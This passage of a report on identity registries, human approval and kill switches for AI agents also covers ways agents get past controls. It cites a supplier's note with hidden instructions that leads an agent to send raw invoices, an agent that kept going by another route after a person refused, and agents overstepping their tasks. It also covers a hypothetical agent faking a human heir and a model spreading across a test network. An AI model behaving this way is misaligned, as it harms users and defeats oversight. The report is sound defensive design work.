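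- **This person.** The face or key must match the one on file for Alice. A check that accepts any living person would accept her flatmate.
- **Now.** The hotel or bank sends a random value that works once and expires after, say, two minutes. Otherwise software could save an approval from last week and use it again.
- **This action.** Alice's signature covers the hotel's name, the amount and the dates. If the agent changes the amount to $2,850 afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

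The last requirement also affects who writes the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) takes the details from a separate monitor that records what the agent is about to do, not from the agent's own description. It checks again if the details change after the person approves them.

Even an approval that meets all three requirements doesn't show that Alice read the request.

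#### How often people approve what they should refuse

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone proves little. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

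Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so an ordinary prompt gives the reviewer no reason to object.

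Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

| Study | What people saw | Share they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One dangerous command among routine requests | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Unsafe requests in an ordinary prompt | 55% |
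| Hossain and colleagues | Unsafe requests with the exact details, the original instructions and a full log | 33% |
| Hossain and colleagues | The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24% |
| Yan | Actions beyond the task, with approval of every action | 40% |

These percentages measure different things. Yan's figure includes a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved, perhaps because they were happy for the assistant to make it. Without that call, the share falls to 32%. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing these requests with an automated check. Still, all three studies found that people let through a substantial share of what they were supposed to stop.

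Tiredness partly explains why people approve agents' actions without checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which some did to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

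But asking people for approval less often may not be enough. In one of Yan's groups, an AI model screened the actions and sent people only ten requests instead of 18. The ten included all seven actions that went too far, and people approved those seven 46% of the time. Exhaustion is an unlikely explanation with so few requests. People may not have compared each action with the original task.

The results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that better information helps more. Most of the improvement came from showing people the exact details of the action, the original instructions and a log of what the agent had done. Spelling out the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per version, the difference could be due to chance. With the consequence spelled out, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (86% instead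 of 92%). When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with the consequence spelled out than with the log.

A designer should therefore require approval only for a few actions that have serious consequences or are hard to undo, and each request should describe the result instead of the command. "Send the raw invoices to your auditor. You said summary totals only" is far easier to judge than a file name. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, which is some evidence that people use their judgement when the question is worth asking. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than safety, though.

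A person's refusal also has to stop the agent from doing the same thing another way. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary. If Alice refuses to let an agent e-mail her bank statement, the system should block the agent from sharing the statement in any way, not only through that e-mail tool.

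#### Letting software do the reviewing

Anthropic addresses this with a classifier, a model that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. It stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. The human testers caught six of the 116 it missed. A person who approves requests by habit would therefore have added very little to the classifier. Anthropic has made this automatic review the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans, so many users no longer approve each action unless they change the setting.

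This is probably safer than reflexive clicking, but it takes these agents further from having a human in the loop in the strict sense. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Owners could instead set rules in advance. In another of Yan's groups, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group blocked less than the people who had to review every action, but reported no less control. Yan assigned some of its members later and not at random, which slightly weakens the comparison. Still, the result suggests that a registrar shouldn't expect owners to write strict rules. A default spending limit that owners must deliberately raise would be safer than a blank form.

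### Limits on the action itself

In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) starts from the possibility that an agent won't identify itself. When an agent works inside the customer's own browser or phone, as some do, the service sees the customer's usual account and device whether the customer or the agent is acting. Loosemore concludes that services should treat a valid session as evidence that somebody controls the account, not that a human performed the action.

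When an agent carries evidence, Loosemore would have the service check who runs it and what the person allowed. In every case, the service should also cap the action, ask the person for a fresh confirmation, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. These safeguards work even if the agent shows no credential.

Suppose software in Alice's browser tries to cancel her energy contract. The supplier could send a confirmation to her phone, post her a receipt and let her reverse the cancellation within 14 days. The supplier wouldn't need to work out whether she has an agent, let alone whether the agent is registered.

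The cap and the chance to undo seem the most valuable of Loosemore's limits, because neither depends on Alice paying attention at the right moment. She can approve a fresh confirmation as carelessly as any other prompt, and a receipt helps only if she reads it. None of these limits works well for a disclosure of medical records, which nobody can undo. Loosemore also admits that early successes in payments may not carry over to benefits, health or housing.

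These limits protect Alice and the supplier, but they don't identify who is responsible when an agent harms somebody else. If the agent floods Bob's calendar, Bob still needs the registry to find its owner. A service that handles anything costly should use both the limits and the registry.

### Telling the owner about new agents

Notifying the owner of each new agent can reveal a registration they never made, provided the notice arrives somewhere the owner's agents can't reach. The notice should include the agent's name and permissions, the account that requested it, and a button that suspends the agent immediately.

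Owners will ignore notices if there are too many. For a company whose software creates forty agents a day, one daily list with the most powerful agents at the top is better than forty messages. Microsoft lets people see all the agents they own or sponsor in one place, which helps anyone who already suspects a problem.

### Handing over when a sponsor leaves

The person responsible for an agent may resign while the agent keeps working. Microsoft Entra then automatically makes the departing sponsor's manager the new sponsor, so the sponsor field is never empty. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without extra configuration, the transfer happens silently, so the manager may not know about it, and the agent keeps all its permissions.

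A company can set up three tasks to run when a sponsor leaves or changes jobs: e-mail the manager, e-mail any other sponsors, and transfer the sponsorship to the manager. Microsoft describes the automatic transfer as applying when a sponsor leaves the organisation. Priya, the retail manager who only moved to another team, could therefore remain the sponsor of 120 stock-checking agents unless her company had set up the transfer for job changes too.

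None of the three tasks that Microsoft lists includes a step where the new sponsor accepts the role, although Microsoft presents the notifications as a way to get a human to acknowledge each change. An e-mail shows only that the system sent it. The manager may also be a poor choice of sponsor. If six people on one team each sponsor 20 agents and the team closes, their manager inherits 120 agents without knowing what most of them do.

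The company would do better to treat the manager as a temporary sponsor. The manager would have, say, 14 days to accept each group of agents, pass it to somebody who agrees to take it, or switch it off. If nobody accepted in time, the system would remove the agents' permission to spend money or change records, then disable them after another two weeks. This would stop some useful agents at inconvenient moments, so the company should exempt any that would be dangerous to stop suddenly and give those agents two sponsors from the start. Microsoft's preview policies can already require a minimum number of sponsors.

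### Stopping an agent everywhere

Microsoft lets a company stop agents at three levels. A sponsor can disable a single agent. An administrator can disable a blueprint, which blocks every agent created from it. Microsoft calls this a "rapid kill-switch". An administrator can also use a policy to block all agents in the company, but Microsoft warns that this can cause existing agents to fail and push teams towards less transparent kinds of identity.

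According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, policies aimed at agent identities do not cover an agent that acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra treats the user as the subject of that request. An administrator who blocked "all agents" this way might leave many of them working. Such a policy also does not prevent a blueprint from obtaining a token to create more agents. In an emergency, disabling the agents and blueprints themselves as well is safer.

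An agent can also be only partly disabled. Rencore, whose software checks Microsoft systems for such problems, flags agents whose user account is disabled but whose identity is still active. Such an agent loses its mailbox and disappears from the company's chat system, so colleagues may assume it is gone, but it can still obtain tokens and use the permissions assigned to its identity.

#### How long it takes

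The harm an agent can do before it stops depends on the whole delay, not only on the registrar's part:

```
total delay = time to notice + time to disable + time until services refuse it
```

Faster revocation is no substitute for somebody who is watching the agent. In a hypothetical case, Alice takes six hours to notice that her agent is misbehaving and ten minutes to find the right page and disable it, and services accept the agent's token for another hour. The agent could therefore misbehave for seven hours and ten minutes. Cutting the life of tokens from an hour to five minutes would shorten that by 55 minutes, while an alert that got her attention within half an hour would shorten it by five and a half hours.

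The final delay depends on how changes reach relying services. Entra checks policy when an agent requests a token, so a service, like Bob's agent in SAGA, might miss a block imposed a minute later. The service could instead check every request with the registrar. It would then detect a block sooner, but the registrar would see whom each agent deals with, and the service couldn't complete the check if the registrar were offline. A reasonable compromise is for the service to accept a recent token for reading a timetable, but check with the registrar before letting an agent move money or delete anything.

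### When the owner has died

If Alice dies, her accounts may keep working for months, and her agent can keep running. A policy for idle agents won't catch this because the agent is still active, but periodic reconfirmation will, as long as the agent is suspended if she doesn't respond. The person handling her estate could then register the agent in their own name, with new keys, or close it.

This assumes that somebody can switch the agent off. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* deals with blockchain agents that earn their own money and pay for their own computing. Such an agent stops when its wallet is empty, but anyone can revive it, even decades later, by adding funds. Part of this already exists in Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents hold their own wallets and create successors.

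The paper responds with a fictional technical standard dated February 20, 2035. Every agent on the blockchain must have a human owner and a named heir, and succession works as follows:

1. A registry receives proof that the owner has died.
2. The heir, who must be a verified human, has a limited time to claim the agent.
3. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new person to take charge.
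4. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs.

The paper also describes a weakness in its own proposal. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and then take over the agents. To prevent this, the paper proposes requiring several independent witnesses, each with a deposit at stake, and delaying the transfer so that the owner can object by proving they are alive. An ordinary registrar should also delay transfers, since a thief could just as well deceive a company's help desk with a forged death certificate. Worse, a contract that transfers valuable agents when a particular person dies gives somebody a reason to kill that person.

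In the last attack, the agent formally complies with the rules by inventing a human heir. It buys personhood credentials, hires people through labour platforms to pass the biometric checks, and names the fake person as its heir. When its owner dies, ownership passes to an identity the agent controls, and the registry lists a verified owner who does not exist. Requiring a human heir therefore works only if the registry can reliably check that the heir is human.

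The hired people really are human, so a check that never mistook software for a person would still accept them, just as Idena's puzzles accepted people who had sold control of their accounts. The registrar would also have to confirm that the heir knows about the agent and can control it, for instance by having the heir pause it during a live call. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* is speculative design, and its two creators played both sides with the help of language models, so it isn't evidence that any agent has tried this. But the weakness it identifies doesn't depend on the blockchain or on the year 2035.

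For most personal agents, suspension is a better default than inheritance because it removes the risk of a fake heir. Named heirs make more sense for agents that hold money or that other people depend on. On a blockchain, suspension cancels only the registry entry, and the agent will keep trading as long as other services deal with it.

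## Making other services refuse unregistered agents

Losing its registry entry limits an agent only when it needs a service that checks the registry. An unregistered agent can still read public web pages, write code and send messages to anyone who accepts them. But if it tries to pay for a hotel or rent a server, a bank or cloud company that checks the registry can refuse it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* predicts that unregistered copies of agents will be able to obtain less as more services check for registration. These checks don't stop an agent that steals computing power, because it doesn't go through a seller who could refuse it. The paper cites an Anthropic experiment in which a freely available model spread to all eight machines of a test network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into.

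### Where refusal could work

| Service | What it would check | What it would lose by refusing | How an agent might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment company | An active entry and a spending limit | Fees on agents' purchases | Cryptocurrency |
| Cloud company | Who answers for the rented machine | Sales | Stolen or privately owned machines |
| Website or app | An active entry and the user's permission | Customers who use agents, and people it mistakes for agents | Working inside the user's own browser |
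| Another agent | A signature that matches the registry | Useful offers from unregistered agents | Going through a registered agent |

Payment services are probably the best place to start, because banks already identify their customers. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who report on a workshop of 25 specialists, propose that agents show identification for serious steps such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. They compare this with the rules for people, who need identification to open an account but not to pay in cash. A payment company that refused too many agents would lose business in a growing market. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu cite a survey in which 42% of consumers would let AI do all their shopping in at least one product category.

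Strict limits could also push agents towards cryptocurrency, where nobody checks identities and payments are hard to reverse. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train their agents to avoid cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly tells them to use it. That should help with ordinary agents, but people may be able to remove such training from openly released models. *How to Count AIs* cites a version of one such OpenAI model from which other people had removed most of the safeguards.

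Sellers of computing power could stop an unregistered agent from running, but only if all of them refused it. If each of 20 cloud companies independently had a 95% chance of refusing unregistered agents, the chance that at least one would accept them would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. To get money from Alice's account, however, an agent has to get past her bank, so that bank's refusal is enough to protect her. Voluntary refusal therefore does more to protect the service that refuses than to stop the agent from running.

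A website first has to recognise that its visitor is an agent. Suppose a shop has 100,000 visitors a day, of whom 2,000 are unregistered agents and the rest are people. A detector that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would turn away 1,800 agents and 980 people. The shop could ask flagged visitors to prove they are human, but that would burden people with a rule meant for agents. The detector may also miss an agent that works in a customer's own browser and account, because it can look exactly like the customer.

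Refusal is easiest between agents. Bob's agent in SAGA already rejects a caller without the registrar's signature. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a similar rule for companies. Their agents often run under a supervisor, a program that handles every connection the agents open, and it can refuse to pass messages to or from an outside agent that shows no valid registration. No outsider has to cooperate, and the same rule catches agents that employees have set up without permission. The company may miss a cheaper quote from a supplier's unregistered agent, but most companies could accept that.

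### Whether services would check without a law

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect some services to check agents' registration voluntarily, because a seller wants to know whom it can sue. They give four reasons why this won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and so had no chance to check. Some agents will present false credentials. Some businesses, such as sellers of illegal goods, prefer not to know who their customers are. And an honest business may avoid checking because it costs money and nobody can blame the business for what it didn't know.

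*Law at the Speed of AI* is more hopeful, arguing that any organisation can adopt the rule today without waiting for others, and that each one that does gives its trading partners a reason to register their agents. Hadfield and colleagues would also start without legislation.

Each view seems right about a different kind of service. A payment company that lets a fraudulent agent through often loses its own money, so it has a good reason to check. A cloud company whose rented machine is used to attack a hospital may lose nothing, and checking would cost it sales. Governments should concentrate on the second kind of service.

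### The A-corp

*How to Count AIs* proposes the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, as a legal solution. This is the new kind of company that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want for both thin and thick identity. An A-corp could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. AIs would run it, and identifiable humans would have to own it. It would work roughly like this:

1. The human owner gives the A-corp's master certificate to an AI manager.
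2. The manager issues narrower credentials to other AIs. One might read e-mail but not send money, and another might buy things for up to $100.
3. A public registry lists each agent's key with its limits, such as a maximum contract of $10,000 or a final date.
4. A seller checks the agent's signature and limits against the registry before agreeing to anything.

An action without a valid certificate is not legally an act of the A-corp. If a purchasing agent with a $10,000 limit tried to sign a $50,000 contract, the check would fail, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. The agent's authority is therefore clearer than a human employee's, which may depend on a private conversation with a manager.

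The scheme ensures that a human owns the company, but software can register agents under it. This drops SAGA's rule that only a human may register an agent, though a person can still be held responsible for what the agent does.

The law would require any agent that takes economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp and show its credentials, and businesses would have to check them. A business that didn't could share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and anyone who presented forged credentials could face civil or criminal penalties.

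Under shared liability, if an unregistered agent cheated a customer out of $20,000 through an online marketplace that never checked its registration, the customer might recover the money from the marketplace even if nobody ever found the agent's owner. But a marketplace facing that risk would be tempted to block anything that looks automated. That could shut out people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, one of the uses Flanagan mentions. A better first step seems to be the lighter version Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also describe, which would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

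A seller would normally see the A-corp's name but not the owner's, much as a shop knows that a credit card is valid while the bank knows whose it is. But the paper also says that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans" and describes a registry that stores ownership. A legislature would have to decide whether anyone could look up the owner or only investigators.

One objection is that an AI might behave well until it has enough money to do serious harm, and an A-corp would help it get rich. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that money in a registered company is visible and a court can confiscate it, whereas an AI with no legal way to build wealth would gather resources in secret. Their reply is persuasive only if the court acts before the AI moves the money.

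Delaware and Argentina are considering similar plans. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), drafted in June, would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company". According to The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, each company would have a single human or corporate member, and an agent's contract would bind the company only if the company's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. Argentina's government has proposed companies that need no shareholders, but a human would still have to answer for their debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026). An A-corp, by contrast, needs a human owner.

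### AULA and earlier proposals

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would tie every agent that does anything consequential to at least one legal person, which can be a company or a government department. The agent would not become a legal person. The paper compares registering agents to registering companies, cars and ships, which must be registered before they can trade, use public roads or sail abroad.

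An owner should register an agent when creating it, because a later entry can't show who authorised what the agent did before. A registrar independent of AI companies would keep the register, so a government wouldn't have to trust a company's statements about its own agents. The government could run the register itself or accredit someone else to. The paper calls its public record "name-blind" because it leaves out personal names.

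The paper relies on directors' existing duty of care rather than a special fine for services that fail to check. It argues that once registration exists, dealing with an unregistered agent is an avoidable risk. A regulator could also make registration a condition of regulated work. These arguments seem strongest for banks and other large companies with lawyers and auditors, and weakest for a small website that would never expect anyone to ask whether it checks.

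AULA is still largely a design, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. Any government that adopted AULA would also rely on Nooriam, the company that maintains its protocols, for specifications and testing, at least until a standards body took over.

The paper reviews several earlier proposals, including that of Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, which has three tiers:

- **Basic** registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
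- **Standard** registration also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and how independently it acts. In return, the deployer gets legal protection.
- **Full** registration adds a bond, which is money set aside for claims, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read.

Werbach wants benefits, rather than a government mandate, to motivate people to register. The main benefit is limited liability, which courts could remove in cases of abuse. Insurers could use the records to set prices, and affordable insurance would give owners another reason to register.

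However, limited liability can make an owner less careful. If Alice's liability were capped at a $5,000 bond and her agent caused $40,000 of harm, the victims would be $35,000 short unless a court lifted the cap. The bond therefore has to grow with what the agent can do. AULA tries to prevent unauthorised acts, whereas Werbach's bond and dispute procedure deal with them afterwards. Victims would prefer prevention, but no advance check catches everything, so a bond would still be useful.

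Avishka Wickramaratna's proposal, also covered in the paper's review, has a person authorise an agent's first permissions on a hardware signing device. This is similar to the touch-operated key that would repair SAGA.

Hadfield and colleagues want each agent to carry a pseudonymous identifier, similar to a number plate. The other party to a deal could ignore it, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for more, such as proof that the agent is authorized to transfer a large sum. A neutral third party could hold the owner's name and release it through a legal process if the agent caused harm.

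| Proposal | Who may stand behind an agent | Who sees the name | What happens to a service that doesn't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-corp | Identifiable humans | Investigators, if they need it | It could share liability for the harm |
| AULA | Any legal person | Not the public, because the register is name-blind | It carries the risk, and its directors may have to explain why |
| Werbach | A responsible deployer | Insurers, courts and others who use the record | Nothing specific, since the incentives are for owners |
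| Hadfield and colleagues | Any legal person | The registry, and others by permission or legal process | Nothing, because checking is optional |

Only the A-corp plan requires human owners, so a registrar using another plan would have to add its own rule to require a verified human for every entry.

### Registries open to any agent

Some designers think a registry shouldn't require a human. They think its purpose is to let others recognise an agent they have dealt with before, so each service can decide which agents to trust.

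The Ethereum standard ERC-8004 combines three registries, which *Toward Web 4.0* lists as identity, reputation and validation. A service could use them to recognise an agent, see how its earlier dealings went and look for outside checks of its work, without a central registrar having to examine anyone's passport. Only two of the 13 Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI agents had reached final status when the paper appeared in May 2026, although developers often use drafts in working products.

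*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026; latest version dated October 27) describes the most detailed alternative. It states that human operators are "accommodated but not required". An agent can enrol by itself, without a CAPTCHA or a web page for a person to click through.

Drake limits the number of agents by tying them to hardware instead of people. In the two strongest of its five tiers, each identity needs a physical chip or security token that the manufacturer vouches for and that can support only one identity. If a token costs $30, Alice would have to spend $15,000 on hardware for the five hundred agents she uses to praise her restaurant. A runaway agent could no longer register thousands of others with a loop, though it might still use the chips in computers it had broken into. The lowest tier needs only a software key, so a service has to refuse that tier to limit the number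 of agents.

This system has advantages over a human check. It requires no face scan and excludes nobody for lacking a passport. An agent's identifier is permanent, so a bad reputation stays attached to it even if it changes its name or moves to another registrar. The agent can also keep its identity if the company that registered it closes.

But if an agent empties Bob's account, he can't learn from its record whom to sue, because Drake forbids the central registry to include operators' contact details. The design also has no administrative "kill switch", so nobody can revoke an identity centrally, and each service has to block the agent on its own. Drake presents this as protection against abuse by the registry, and it would be, but it also means each bank has to discover the same thief separately.

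A service could combine the two approaches. Drake allows other organisations to issue statements about an agent and attach them to its permanent identifier. One statement could confirm that a verified human is responsible for the agent. A bank would insist on this statement, but a discussion forum might not. This seems better than trying to make one registry suit both, as long as the organisation that checks the human can withdraw its statement.

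The document is an individual draft, a type that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. The IETF has not adopted it. The draft expires on April 30, 2027, and should be cited only as work in progress, according to its introduction. Drake's own project, 1id.com, is among the systems that already implement it.

### What the law requires in late 2026

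The EU's AI Act comes closest to a binding registration rule. Articles 49 and 71 require a provider of certain high-risk AI systems to register itself and each system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. The provider must also register any system that falls within the Act's listed high-risk fields but that it has judged not to be high-risk. The Act's duties apply in stages, so a provider should check the current start date.

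The database records the company that supplies a system, not the people who use agents built on it, so one entry could cover agents run by a thousand people. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that most agents probably fall outside the listed categories. Estonia's proposed agent code would link agents to people, but it is a national bill.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that explains how existing law applies to new technology, published a statement on AI harm in July 2026. The taskforce concluded that English private law can generally deal with unintended harm through contract, negligence and professional duties, but left open how liability works for agents that carry out many steps on their own. The statement doesn't bind courts or create a register.

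A Singapore case shows how a court can connect software with a person without a registry. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a fault led trading programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, claiming a mistake. In deciding whose knowledge of the mistake counted, the majority of the Court of Appeal chose the programmer's. This worked because the programs followed fixed rules that a person had written. The same test would be much harder to apply to an agent that makes its own plans, and a court would first need to know whose agent it was.

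China has required many online services to check their users' real identities since its Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and under rules from 2023 it requires providers of some public AI services to file their algorithms with the government. These duties apply to people's accounts and companies' services, so neither by itself links an agent to a particular person. Anyone setting up a registry in China or Singapore should check for newer rules on agents before relying on these general ones.

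None of the measures above requires a person to register an agent in their own name. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code*, one of the few enacted American laws that mention AI agents, does not require this either. It bars AI agents from holding nursing licences.

#### The American bill

The main federal proposal is Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on July 21, 2026. It was before the Senate's commerce committee when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* described an earlier draft as creating a list of software providers that people could use to establish human ownership of agents.

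That draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), is less strict than this suggests. An agent's provider would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and one registration could cover all the provider's agents. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first, and it or an approved certifier would have 180 days to evaluate them. A person who runs an agent only for themselves also counts as a provider, so Alice would have to register if she ran her own. Each user must expressly authorise an agent, but the draft doesn't define a user as a verified human.

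The bill's main aim is to make large platforms accept agents. Under the draft, a platform with more than 50 million American customers would have to let users' agents in on fair terms. It could refuse an agent if the provider hadn't registered, if the agent repeatedly helped with fraud, or if the customer had withdrawn consent. It could also set security standards, but if it refused an agent for failing them, it would have to tell the FTC, give the provider a reason and allow time to fix the problem. These duties are useful because a shop that earns money from advertisements has a commercial reason to keep out even safe agents.

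Under the draft, a platform "may" refuse unregistered providers, so admitting one would apparently break no rule. This is much weaker than the A-corp's duty to check. The draft is stricter about delegation. An agent would need the user's specific permission to pass its authority to somebody else's agent, and the second agent would have the same duties. This clause doesn't seem to cover a provider's own sub-agents.

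Davis Wright Tremaine points out two gaps in the bill. The bill doesn't settle who pays when a properly identified agent does something its user never authorised. It also expects agents to access a platform through a separate channel, so it doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to be the user. Both gaps matter for enforcement. In the second case, an agent that would be refused through the separate channel has a strong incentive to use the browser instead.

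#### An official's call for agent identities

In August 2026, Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system that would include AI agents. According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Cossa said the government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across its agencies and planned to begin testing tools in the autumn. The speech was about the government's own systems and imposed no duty on anyone else. Cossa was concerned with what an agent may do with government data, and controlling that doesn't require proof that a human registered the agent.

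#### Getting services to check in the meantime

A registrar can't wait for these bills, so it has to give services a reason to consult it. It could offer a guarantee, such as paying a service up to $1,000 if a registered agent causes a loss and the listed owner turns out not to exist. If 1% of entries had no real owner and 2% of those led to a full claim, the guarantee would cost 0.01 × 0.02 × $1,000, or 20 cents per agent. Fraudsters would try to register fake owners and claim the money, so the registrar would have to investigate each claim and pay only services it had approved. Even so, the guarantee would give small shops a reason to check, and the registrar would lose money whenever its human check failed.
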